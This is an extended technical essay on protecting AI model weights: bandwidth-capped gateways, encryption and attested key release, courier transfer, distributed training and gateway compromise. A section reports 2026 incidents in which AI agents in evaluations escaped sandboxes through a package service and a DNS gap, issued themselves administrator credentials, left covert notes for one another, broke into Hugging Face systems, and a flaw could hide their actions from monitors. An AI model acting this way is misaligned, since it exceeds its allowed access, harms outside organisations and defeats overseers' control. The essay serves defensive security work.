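MIRI's working paper proposes moving the closed facility into the operator's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. At least three separate computer systems check the data there, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. A result leaves only if they all agree. The inspector's system could signal one bit by deliberately disagreeing, so the two sides have to set a limit on such disagreements.

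This facility needs stricter protection than the cluster's own gateway because the inspector controls programmable computers inside it that work directly on weights and customer data. But it can be small and slow, since it checks only samples and no customers are waiting for its results.

Much of MIRI's case depends on a state wanting to cheat without getting caught. An ordinary attacker can try again after failing, but a state that breaks an agreement may face serious consequences the first time an inspector finds proof.

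Readers questioned this after Cankaya posted a version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* on the forum LessWrong. One argued that software looking for forbidden uses would raise many false alarms, and that a cheating state could make its violations resemble these errors until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. The objection is serious because a wrong hash proves a mismatch but doesn't show whether fraud or a faulty memory chip caused it. MIRI's paper acknowledges the problem and calls for tests to find typical errors and an agreed procedure for investigating them, but it doesn't yet provide either.

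Another objection was that exact reruns would force operators to freeze or repeatedly recheck their software, which could drive serious work to data centres outside the agreement. Cankaya replied that inference is usually repeatable under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this but still considered training much harder. A sensible first agreement might therefore cover only inference, with separate tests of finished models.

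Readers also pointed out that the scheme can't detect data centres the inspector doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and regards this as a mainly political problem that has to be solved first. Until then, a successful inspection is evidence only about sites that states have declared or inspectors have found by other means.

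## Moving complete model weights between sites

A gateway keeps model weights inside the cluster, but their owner sometimes needs them elsewhere. A developer may want to run its model in a second data centre or on a cloud provider's machines, keep an off-site backup in case of fire, or train one model at several sites. Some customers, especially governments, want the model on their own computers.

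In May 2025, an OpenAI representative with armed guards brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes this account from Keating's (2026) Vox report, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI had planned to run a model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado, by then on a classified network. Users on a closed network can't send prompts to a developer's servers, so the model has to be installed on their network.

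### Why a cap delays the owner more than a thief

A bandwidth cap limits the owner's transfers as much as a thief's. At 10 Mbit/s, sending out a 1-terabyte model takes 9.3 days. At 64 kbit/s, roughly the limit calculated earlier for 90 days of protection, it takes almost four years.

Moving the weights can take the owner longer than it would take a thief, because the owner needs an exact copy if the second site is to give the same answers as the first. A thief may accept some loss of quality and shrink the weights sixteenfold, which cuts the transfer from 9.3 days to 14 hours.

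It's safer to keep the cap in place and give whole models a separate route than to install a switch that lifts the cap for approved transfers. An attacker who found a way to operate the switch could use the same fast link. The separate route has to be fast, so its security must come from encryption and from the people who supervise it.

### Encrypting the weights before they leave

*Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), describes a "model provisioning procedure" for transferring model weights. The owner encrypts the weights and ensures that only an approved trusted execution environment (TEE) can get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the encrypted file as unreadable without the key, so it can be kept in ordinary cloud storage with weaker protection than the machines that decrypt it.

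First, a machine inside the source enclave generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it. Ciphers can safely protect only so much data with one key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed that limit. AES-GCM, a widely used method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in a single operation. A 1-terabyte model must therefore be split into at least 15 pieces, each encrypted with a number that the machine never reuses with the same key.

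Many systems then encrypt the data key with a second key, a technique called envelope encryption. The encrypted data key can travel with the file. The second key stays in a key management service, a system that decrypts on request but never releases the keys it holds.

Next, the source machine hashes each encrypted piece and lists the hashes with the model version and destination. After two people approve the transfer, the machine signs the list. Because the hashes cover the encrypted data, the destination can reject a damaged or substituted piece before any complicated software opens it.

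Unless the developer trained the model inside a TEE, an unencrypted copy still exists outside one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer either harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or train the model and encrypt the weights inside a TEE from the start. They call the first option "best-effort", and a forgotten temporary file would defeat it.

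### Releasing the key to the right machine

The encrypted file can now travel, but the destination can't use it yet. It first has to prove which program it is running, through the attestation process described under boundary monitoring. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the exchange has four steps:

1. The destination's TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
2. It sends a document, signed by its hardware, that contains hashes of its software and a freshly generated public key.
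3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the data key with the fresh public key and sends it back.

Only the TEE that generated the public key has the matching private key, so no one else can decrypt the last message. With envelope encryption, the TEE also sends the encrypted data key, which the service decrypts before step 4.

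These messages are only a few kilobytes. Even a 10-kilobyte document passes through a 10 Mbit/s gateway in 8 milliseconds, so the key can use a narrow link while the file travels by another route. The owner should release the key last, after the file has arrived and its hashes match the signed list. Anyone who steals the file in transit then gets only encrypted data, because the key is still at the source.

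Attestation proves what a machine is running but not where it is. A genuine chip in a thief's warehouse, running the approved program, could produce an equally valid document. The key service should therefore accept only specific chips. The SL5 draft helps by requiring accelerators to have identity keys built in during manufacture. The owner can record these identities at installation and have staff at the destination confirm that the machines are still in their racks.

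### The key becomes the target

Encryption moves much of the risk from a terabyte file to a 32-byte key, which can be sent in 26 microseconds under a 10 Mbit/s cap. An attacker who already has the encrypted file needs only the key, or permission to use it through the key service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
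| The cloud provider's own service | Can have built-in support for attestation | A stolen administrator account may be enough to decrypt the weights |
| A machine the model owner controls | The cloud provider can't change the access rules | Needs an external connection and well-built custom software |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | Hard to build, especially where the TEE has no permanent storage |

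The first option is the most convenient and probably the easiest to get wrong. Someone who can't decrypt the weights but can edit the access policy can grant themselves permission. The owner also has to revoke retired enclaves' access, as with old versions of an inspection program.

Meeting RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively means using the third option. If a TEE has no permanent storage, the operator can leave it running and hold the key in its encrypted memory. A power failure could then destroy the key and make every backup encrypted with it unreadable, so the operator needs a second TEE with the same key, preferably on a separate power supply.

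If the key that encrypts the weights never leaves its enclave, another site can't use it to decrypt them. One solution is a temporary transfer key, which the source enclave sends directly to the attested destination enclave. The destination decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with its own permanent key, and sends the source confirmation that the transfer is complete. Both sides then delete the transfer key and log the deletion.

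Deleting the key also gives some protection against attackers who copy the encrypted file and wait, because they can no longer steal the key from either site years later. They might still break the cipher, perhaps with a future quantum computer, so a stolen encrypted model remains a serious loss. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, because a single leak would expose them all.

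### What current accelerators leave exposed

The procedure should end with the accelerator decrypting the weights in its own memory. The server's main processor then handles only encrypted data, so an attacker who controls the operating system can't read the model. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and to encrypt any output before restoring access.

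Commercial chips don't fully meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a TEE in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor can therefore expose weights on the accelerator. Manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, which matters particularly when weights move to another organisation, whose staff can open the server.

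A third gap is that a compromised host might get weights out by combining several approved operations that may each be harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. One remedy, from the 2024 research design Ascend-CC, is for the chip's firmware to check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, developers can merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together. This approach doesn't depend on the chip manufacturer, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

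Training is harder to protect than inference. Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues (2026) say that existing TEEs scale poorly and remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks on large workloads. They have a reason to stress these faults because they are proposing an alternative, but the SL5 draft also lists the timely availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. New hardware features take years to develop, so for now the destination needs guards, locks and trusted staff as good as those at the source, whatever its attestation documents prove.

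### Two encryptors on each link

The SL5 draft confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and bans direct links between enclaves, so whole models have to be moved between them on encrypted physical media. A cable may connect sites in the wider SL5 Network, with the two required encryption devices in series at each end.

The first device encrypts each packet, and the second encrypts the result with a separate key. The devices at the other end remove the layers in reverse order. Someone tapping the cable has to break both layers, and a single flaw is less likely to compromise both because the devices come from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues require each device to meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Government contractors can get devices that meet a stricter NSA standard, and the draft leaves open whether Level 3 is enough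 without those devices.

Each connection has four of these devices in series, which makes it less reliable because traffic stops if any one fails closed. If each device works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. A second set in parallel would reduce this to about eight minutes but give the operator another crossing to guard. The draft also leaves open how to provide this redundancy.

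Traffic that leaves the hardened area around a Weight Enclave must run through a protected distribution system, such as a reinforced conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. This is practical between neighbouring buildings but hard to imagine over hundreds of kilometres.

### How a drive compares with a capped link

If two people carry a storage drive from one site to another and the whole job, including copying, takes a day, a 1-terabyte model moves at an average of 93 Mbit/s, over nine times the speed of a 10 Mbit/s link. The advantage grows with the amount of data, because carrying a case of drives takes no longer than carrying one.

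| Load | 1 Mbit/s link | 10 Mbit/s link | Average rate if delivered in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of finished weights | 93 days | 9.3 days | 93 Mbit/s |
| 20 TB training checkpoint | 5.1 years | 185 days | 1.85 Gbit/s |

Copying data to and from hard drives can take longer than transporting them. At 250 megabytes a second, writing 1 terabyte to a drive takes 67 minutes, and reading it back takes another 67. For 20 terabytes, each step takes 22 hours, so a single large drive would miss the one-day target. Splitting the data across ten drives and copying in parallel reduces each step to a little over two hours.

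The drive also lets data leave without counting toward the link's cap. Moving 1 terabyte a week by drive averages 13 Mbit/s, which is more than the link is allowed to carry. The operator therefore has to treat every machine that can write to removable media as part of the boundary, and limit how many drives leave and who can approve them.

### Training across several sites

These rules get in the way of training one model at several sites. In conventional training, groups of chips combine their corrections after every step, which takes far more bandwidth than any anti-theft cap allows. A method called DiLoCo makes this exchange less frequent. Each of *M* sites starts with the same weights *θ* and trains alone for *H* steps, ending with its own weights *θₘ*. The sites then average their changes:

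Δ = (1/*M*) Σₘ (*θ* − *θₘ*)

A second optimisation step uses Δ to update the shared weights, and each site continues from there.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from Google that lets sites work at different speeds. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so the whole model is exchanged every 24 steps. A central synchroniser merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slow sites. In tests on models of up to 9 billion weights, the method matched the quality of conventional training and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

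Even occasional synchronisation between training sites needs far more bandwidth than a capped enclave allows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a run with a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which is 200 to 500 times faster than a 10 Mbit/s cap. That model was small by current standards. If a model's updates take up 1 terabyte and sites synchronise every 24 steps of ten seconds each, each site has to send 1 terabyte every four minutes, or about 33 Gbit/s. The synchroniser would also need its own Weight Enclave, because it holds a full copy of the weights.

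Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange their updates once a day on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. If each step takes ten seconds, the sites would exchange updates every 8,640 steps, an interval 360 times as long as in the Google tests. Those tests do not show that the sites' weights could drift apart for that long and still merge well.

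Reinforcement learning has an advantage because much of the work is generating attempts, which different sites can do independently. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated the attempts for an 8.3-billion-weight model, while one Nvidia B200 accelerator did all the training. The model's success rate on questions about biomedical papers rose from 29 to 63 per cent. This is a company's account of a small experiment, but the division of labour could suit a laboratory with several enclaves.

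A site generating attempts at 16 Mbit/s, the rate calculated earlier for 10,000 copies of a model, would produce 173 gigabytes of text a day. A 10 Mbit/s link can carry only 108 gigabytes a day, but the text fits easily on a small drive. A courier could take the drive to the training site and return with another holding the new weights. The main drawback is that the training site would always be learning from attempts by a model at least a day old. Miahi's experiment doesn't test whether a frontier model would learn well under those conditions.

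A secure long-distance link would avoid much of this delay, but the SL5 draft leaves open whether any such link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryptors in series. If none can, Thiergart and colleagues say, the physical media rule could seriously restrict or rule out training across distant sites. They ask for evidence on the links and for training methods that work with drives. Encryption protects data on the cable but not from a compromised machine at either end. A fast link could also let an intruder in one enclave reach other models stored in the second.

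### Custody and lost drives

For transfers between enclaves, the draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" and leaves the details to the operator. Inside hardened areas, it requires two authorised people to be present at all times. The same rule makes sense during transport, because a lone courier could copy the drive in a hotel room. A second person makes this harder, though the two could still collude or be robbed.

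The operator should record each drive's serial number and put the drive in a container with a numbered seal. Both couriers sign at every handover, and staff at the destination check the seal before anyone requests the decryption key. The couriers shouldn't have the key or any means of obtaining it. A skilled attacker may be able to copy a drive and replace the seal without being detected, so the encryption has to be strong enough to protect the weights on its own.

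The drive can also carry an attack into the destination, because it contains a small computer whose firmware someone could have altered on the way. A separate machine should read the drive, check the signed hashes and pass on only the encrypted pieces. Afterwards the drive should stay at the destination until staff destroy it, because returning it to the source would give an attacker another way to carry data out. Overwriting the drive isn't a reliable alternative to destroying it, because solid-state drives keep spare memory that ordinary commands can't reach.

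If a drive is late, the operator should assume that someone has stolen it. Since the source hasn't yet released the transfer key, staff can delete that key, encrypt the model again with a new one and send another drive. This delays a finished model by about a day. During training, Douillard and colleagues' method can merge the updates that arrived and leave out the missing site's work.

Frequent deliveries make a loss more likely. If four sites exchange updates daily and one of them does the merging, couriers make six deliveries a day, or 2,190 a year. Even if only one delivery in 10,000 goes missing, the chance of losing at least one drive in a year is about 20 per cent.

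For especially valuable models, the operator can split the encrypted file with the XOR method described earlier for keys. One drive carries a terabyte of random data, and the other carries the encrypted model XORed with that data. Either drive alone reveals nothing about the model, even to someone who later breaks the cipher. The drives have to travel separately, with different couriers, because a thief who gets both can restore the encrypted file.

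## What happens when the gateway itself is compromised

All permitted traffic passes through the gateway, so an attacker who controls it may control the traffic, the keys and the logs at once. By contrast, if an encrypted model is split between two drives, a thief has to steal both. The main objection to a single crossing point is that much more depends on it, although one is easier to watch than ten.

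The objection applies most clearly to a gateway built as one machine. Suppose an operator runs the transfer program, the format checks, a 1 Mbit/s rate limit and the log on a single server with a 1 Gbit/s network port. An intruder with administrator rights can switch off the checks, lift the limit and falsify the log. Sending out a 1-terabyte model then takes 2.2 hours instead of 93 days.

An intruder on the gateway still doesn't have the model weights, because the gateway should never store them. To steal them, the intruder also needs control of a machine inside the cluster that can read them. But the inbound host has connections into the cluster, so an intruder there can attack the machines behind it much more directly than someone on the internet could.

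### What an intruder gains on each component

The table assumes that each component runs on its own machine and that the intruder controls only one of them.

| Component | What the intruder gains | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgehead host | Can read and alter passing files, skip signature checks and misuse open connections | Signing keys stored elsewhere, a guard on another machine, a hardware cap |
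| Guard | Can release data in any form, including raw pieces of the weights | The cap, the meter on the outgoing fibre, sampling by the verifier |
| Cap | Can send data as fast as the next slowest part of the link allows | Format rules, alarms on volume |
| Verifier | Can approve altered answers and read its copy of the weights | Format rules, the cap, a very slow link out of the verifier |
| Log store | Can delete evidence and read stored prompts and answers | Everything that blocks traffic |

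The harm from a compromised guard depends on the bandwidth cap. In an internal enclave with a 1 Mbit/s hardware cap, an intruder who controls the guard, the verifier and the log store still needs 93 days to extract a 1-terabyte model, or 5.8 days after compressing it sixteenfold. At the large public cluster discussed earlier, the guard and the verifier provide most of the protection, because without them the cap delays a theft by only about ten minutes.

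Losing the log store makes a theft harder to discover, and the operator may never learn what the attacker took. It doesn't make the theft any faster, because the log doesn't block transfers.

Running the key management service on the bridgehead host risks a much larger loss, because an intruder there might obtain the key to every encrypted backup of the model.

### Gateways side by side and checks in a row

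Simple probability shows when extra equipment helps. All the probabilities here are invented. Let *p*, the chance that an attacker defeats one gateway or check within a year, be 5 per cent.

If a cluster has *n* gateways side by side, an attacker needs to defeat only one. If each gateway fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten gateways with *p* = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

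Two different checks in series work the other way, because stolen data has to get past both. If they fail independently, the attacker succeeds with probability *p*², or 0.25 per cent. If they share a flaw, whatever defeats the first also defeats the second, and the probability stays at 5 per cent. With a chance *c* that they share such a flaw, the overall probability is

*c* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · *p*²

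With *c* = 10 per cent, this comes to 0.5 + 0.225, or about 0.7 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker gets through |
|---|---|
| One gateway with one check | 5% |
| Ten independent gateways side by side | 40% |
| Two independent checks in series | 0.25% |
| Two checks, 10% chance of a shared flaw | 0.73% |
| Three checks, 10% chance of a flaw shared by all | 0.51% |
| Two checks, 5% chance of a shared flaw | 0.49% |

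A small chance of a shared flaw almost triples the risk of the two-check design. It also limits how much adding more checks can reduce that risk. Halving the chance of a shared flaw helps slightly more than adding a third check, and it may well be cheaper.

The 40 per cent figure does not account for how much each gateway can carry. If each of the ten gateways has a tenth of the total cap, or 100 kbit/s, an intruder who breaks into one needs 58 days to send out the compressed model, compared with 5.8 days through a single 1 Mbit/s gateway. Splitting the cap this way makes a partial failure more likely but a complete one less likely.

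There is a good case for using several small gateways, but only if they differ from one another. If ten gateways all run the same software, one flaw can open them all, and the operator still has ten machines to patch and watch. For a laboratory whose traffic fits through a narrow link, one thoroughly tested gateway with different checks in series looks like the better choice.

### Breaches of file-transfer products and edge devices

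Ordinary companies have long sent sensitive files through a single product, and criminals have learned to target these products. In December 2020 and January 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Accellion's File Transfer Appliance, an ageing tool for sending files too large for email. The victims included the Reserve Bank of New Zealand and Australia's corporate regulator. In May 2023, the criminal group Clop exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a similar product from Progress Software, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations.

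Both products held files until they were collected, so intruders found valuable data already there. A gateway that deletes each file after release and never handles whole models exposes much less. A bandwidth cap would probably have helped these victims little, because a personnel file or contract is tiny compared with a model. One flaw in MOVEit exposed many separately managed servers at once, and many of the victims ran no MOVEit server themselves but lost data through a supplier that did.

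Edge devices, such as firewalls and the servers that handle staff logins from home, have a similar weakness. They are exposed to the internet, and an intruder who controls one is already at the network's boundary. In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to check certain Cisco firewalls for intruders. It warned that the attackers could keep control of a device through restarts and software upgrades. In February 2026 CISA told agencies to replace edge devices that no longer receive security updates.

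If an intruder can survive a reinstallation, as the 2025 warning suggests, the operator of a secured cluster has to replace the gateway's hardware after a break-in. The operator should therefore keep tested replacements in stock.

None of these cases gives a value for *p*. Breaches make the news, but nobody counts the gateways that nobody broke into.

### OpenAI's package service in July 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed three cases in which their own models crossed the boundary. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. The first version contains no measures specific to this threat, but Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against state attackers to protect against much of it.

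OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes without direct internet access. The models needed software packages, so the company gave them an internal service that could fetch packages from outside and was, in effect, a gateway. According to OpenAI's technical report, previously unknown flaws in the service became the agents' "principal egress path" to the internet. On 9 July, the ordinary outbound controls refused an agent's direct connection, but the agent then got out through the package service.

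Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for solutions to their test tasks broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The package service combined several functions that a safer design would have separated. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Agents left notes for one another there, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. They also obtained the service's signing key, which let them issue themselves new administrator credentials.

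According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents reached the internet through the service on 26 May. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the notes and the forbidden access. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights in it. The responders took the service offline and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

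Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company's account supports this. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the notes or understand their significance, even though another team had seen them weeks earlier. Gateway logs are of little use if the staff who read them can't reach whoever has the authority to shut the gateway down.

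The alert that finally led to a full investigation came on 19 July, eleven days after agents had regained internet access. A 10 Mbit/s link can carry a 1-terabyte model in 9.3 days, so a cap at that rate would not have stopped a weight thief who went unnoticed for eleven days.

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment. It says it is limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations and no longer allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. Two independent layers enforce this isolation, and further controls are meant to stop workloads or compromised services from changing their own boundaries.

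The tasks contributed to the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Removing impossible tasks should reduce the number of escape attempts, but the boundary still has to withstand the rest.

### An open path in Anthropic's evaluations

The OpenAI case prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three outside organisations.

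In these tests, the expected boundary control was missing rather than broken. After a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular, some test machines had live internet access, although the models were told they had none. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The test machines had no connection to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

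The earliest incidents date from April, but neither company knew about the open path until the review in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't detected the activity either.

Random checks of transcripts would probably have missed it too. With six such runs in 141,006, someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. A much simpler test is to try to open an outside connection from each machine before the work begins. Anthropic lists checks of all internet paths and live monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or exposed them sooner.

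Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. For a gateway operator, this means the rule about a single crossing has to cover machines run by contractors.

### The OpenAI training run of 20 September

OpenAI's boundary failed again after the July repairs. An agent in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the web proxy blocked the agent's direct attempt to contact a public chatbot. But the agent exchanged messages with the chatbot through a gap in the filter for domain name lookups, the requests computers use to find network addresses.

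According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic stop then failed, which left staff unsure whether the run should have ended. They stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also restricts lookups to certain domains. The company called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, which seems fair, since the agent sent only a small number of questions. But OpenAI had based its safety case partly on the false assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet.

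OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and tested the boundary by having its own agents try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes these attempts and a stronger offline environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the results. The agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

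OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence about careless or opportunistic escapes, but a state attacker could use a route that is harder to exploit.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers also found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found them in a pilot review. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

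### Staff who can reach the machines directly

A gateway offers no protection against someone who can physically open the server. Developers often run models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose staff can reach the hardware. An outside critic and Anthropic employees have argued publicly about whether Anthropic's protections cover the risk from these staff.

Anthropic's security policy, updated in May 2025, promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that such a team at a cloud company, with a senior executive's approval, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding Anthropic's weights. The policy excludes sophisticated insiders, but the critic thought few readers would count another company's employees as insiders. The critic guessed that there was a 6 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies would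 consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

One Anthropic employee replied that the company applies its protections in cloud environments as it does elsewhere. Another said that theft with an executive's backing was outside the policy's scope and unlikely, at least until AI becomes far more capable. He believed Anthropic was well protected against partner employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, though he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls.

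Part of the dispute is about wording. The policy defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, which covers many more people than are authorised to use the weights. The second employee had thought the definition covered only the smaller group and said he would push for a clearer version.

Outsiders have a harder time settling the technical question because the company keeps the details of its partnerships confidential. The critic's doubt is reasonable because manufacturers of current accelerators exclude physical attacks from their security claims. A developer that rents machines can reduce the risk with its own guards, cameras and seals, but these must protect every server that decrypts the model.

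### Separate functions and different suppliers

Hardening the host makes a break-in less likely, and splitting the gateway's functions across machines limits what an intruder can do after one. The machine that sends files shouldn't be able to change the guard's rules, reset the meter or edit stored logs. As with the log machine, each function needs its own administrators and login system. Splitting the functions adds machines to maintain and connections between them, any of which may have a flaw.

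Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors from different suppliers, following an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two". They also want hardware in general to come from varied suppliers where feasible. Using guards from two suppliers adds protection if the guards are placed in series, because an attacker then needs a flaw in each. If they are alternative exits, the attacker can choose the weaker one.

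Gateways of different brands may still contain the same software. While testing its boundary, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times, the widely used web programs Node.js, Bun and Envoy include Brotli. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time. A company could therefore have installed every official update on two different gateways and still had the same flaw in both.

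Operators should ask suppliers for a list of the software in each product and compare the lists. They can also combine checks that work in different ways. For example, a content guard has much less in common with a meter that counts light pulses on a fibre than with a second content guard.

### A cap that the host can't change

If an operator can separate only one function from the host, it should probably be the bandwidth cap. The other controls depend on detecting stolen data or suspicious behaviour, which an attacker can disguise. A transmitter that can't exceed 1 Mbit/s limits the loss even when every control before it has failed.

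The cap also limits how much a thief can take when staff respond slowly. On 20 September they needed two and a half hours to stop the run after acknowledging the alert. In that time, a thief could send a whole uncompressed 1-terabyte model through a 1 Gbit/s link. A 10 Mbit/s link would carry 11 gigabytes, or 18 per cent of the compressed model, and a 1 Mbit/s link would carry 1.8 per cent.

But the cap has to cover every exit. OpenAI's agents got out through a supporting service that had its own internet access, and a slow transmitter on the main link wouldn't have limited that traffic.

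### Failing closed and keeping a spare

A gateway should stop all traffic when a protective component breaks. The September run shows why the stopping mechanism needs as much attention as the alarm. If the monitor has to send a stop command, a fault in the command path leaves the gateway open. The operator can instead have the monitor send a new permission every minute and build the gateway to close when none arrives. A broken monitor, cut cable or crashed program then closes the gateway, just as a deliberate stop would.

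This design causes more outages. If the monitor works 99.9 per cent of the time, the gateway closes for nearly nine hours a year even without an attack. An attacker can also cause an outage, for example by sending a file that crashes the guard. A day without exports is usually tolerable for a research enclave, but a public service would lose customers, so its operator has a strong incentive to weaken the rule.

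False alarms also cause downtime. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI immediately halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Suppose there are two alerts a week, staff fail to clear one in five in time, and each halt lasts four hours. The process would be down for about 83 hours a year, or 1 per cent of the time. During the 30-minute investigation, a thief on a 10 Mbit/s link could send 3.6 per cent of the compressed model. A stricter operator could close the gateway at once and let the work inside continue while staff investigate.

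OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the workloads it covers. Long stoppages are more disruptive. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports a two-week pause in one kind of training after the July incident, and the September pause lasted another 11 days. Much of that time went into repairs and tests that would have been less disruptive before the boundary failed.

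During a long outage, staff may be tempted to bypass the gateway with a temporary cable. A spare gateway makes this less likely. If one gateway works 99 per cent of the time, it is down for about 88 hours a year. Two that fail independently are both down for less than an hour a year. But if both stay connected, the attacker has two targets. If each has a *p* = 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 10 per cent.

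The spare is safer left switched off and disconnected until two authorised people bring it into service, although this adds some delay to recovery from every failure. Before connecting the spare, they should find out why the first gateway stopped, because an attacker who crashed it can attack an identical replacement in the same way. The two gateways should share one slow transmitter, or have interlocked transmitters that can't run at the same time, so that the spare doesn't double the cap.

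## Comparing the designs on one example

Suppose a laboratory has to choose a gateway for a cluster that holds a 1-terabyte model. If the model gives the public 100 million 750-word answers a day, about 42 Mbit/s leaves the cluster on average, so a cap of 100 Mbit/s would leave room for busy hours. If only the laboratory's own staff and programs use the model, and it produces a million answers a day, a cap of 1 Mbit/s is enough.

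The laboratory considers five designs:

- A software proxy on a bridgehead host does all the checking and rate limiting on one server with a 1 Gbit/s port.
- A hardware-capped link adds a transmitter that can't exceed the cap.
- A capped link with output verification also has a recorder between the host and the outside world, and a separate verifier that rechecks a sample of answers.
- Two diodes carry prompts in and answers out at up to 1 Gbit/s, with a guard on the outgoing path.
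- With physical media only, no cable leaves the cluster, and couriers carry everything on drives.

### Time to lose the weights

The table assumes that an intruder controls the boundary machine (the guard, in the diode design) and a machine inside that can read the weights. The times in brackets are for a model compressed sixteenfold, to 62.5 gigabytes. This reduces 16-bit weights to about 1 bit each, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers likely feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards.

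| Design | Public service | Internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Software proxy | 2.2 hours (8 minutes) | 2.2 hours (8 minutes) |
| Hardware-capped link | 22 hours (83 minutes) | 93 days (5.8 days) |
| Capped link with output verification | 2.6 years (59 days) | 258 years (16 years) |
| Two diodes with a guard | 2.2 hours (8 minutes) | 2.2 hours (8 minutes) |
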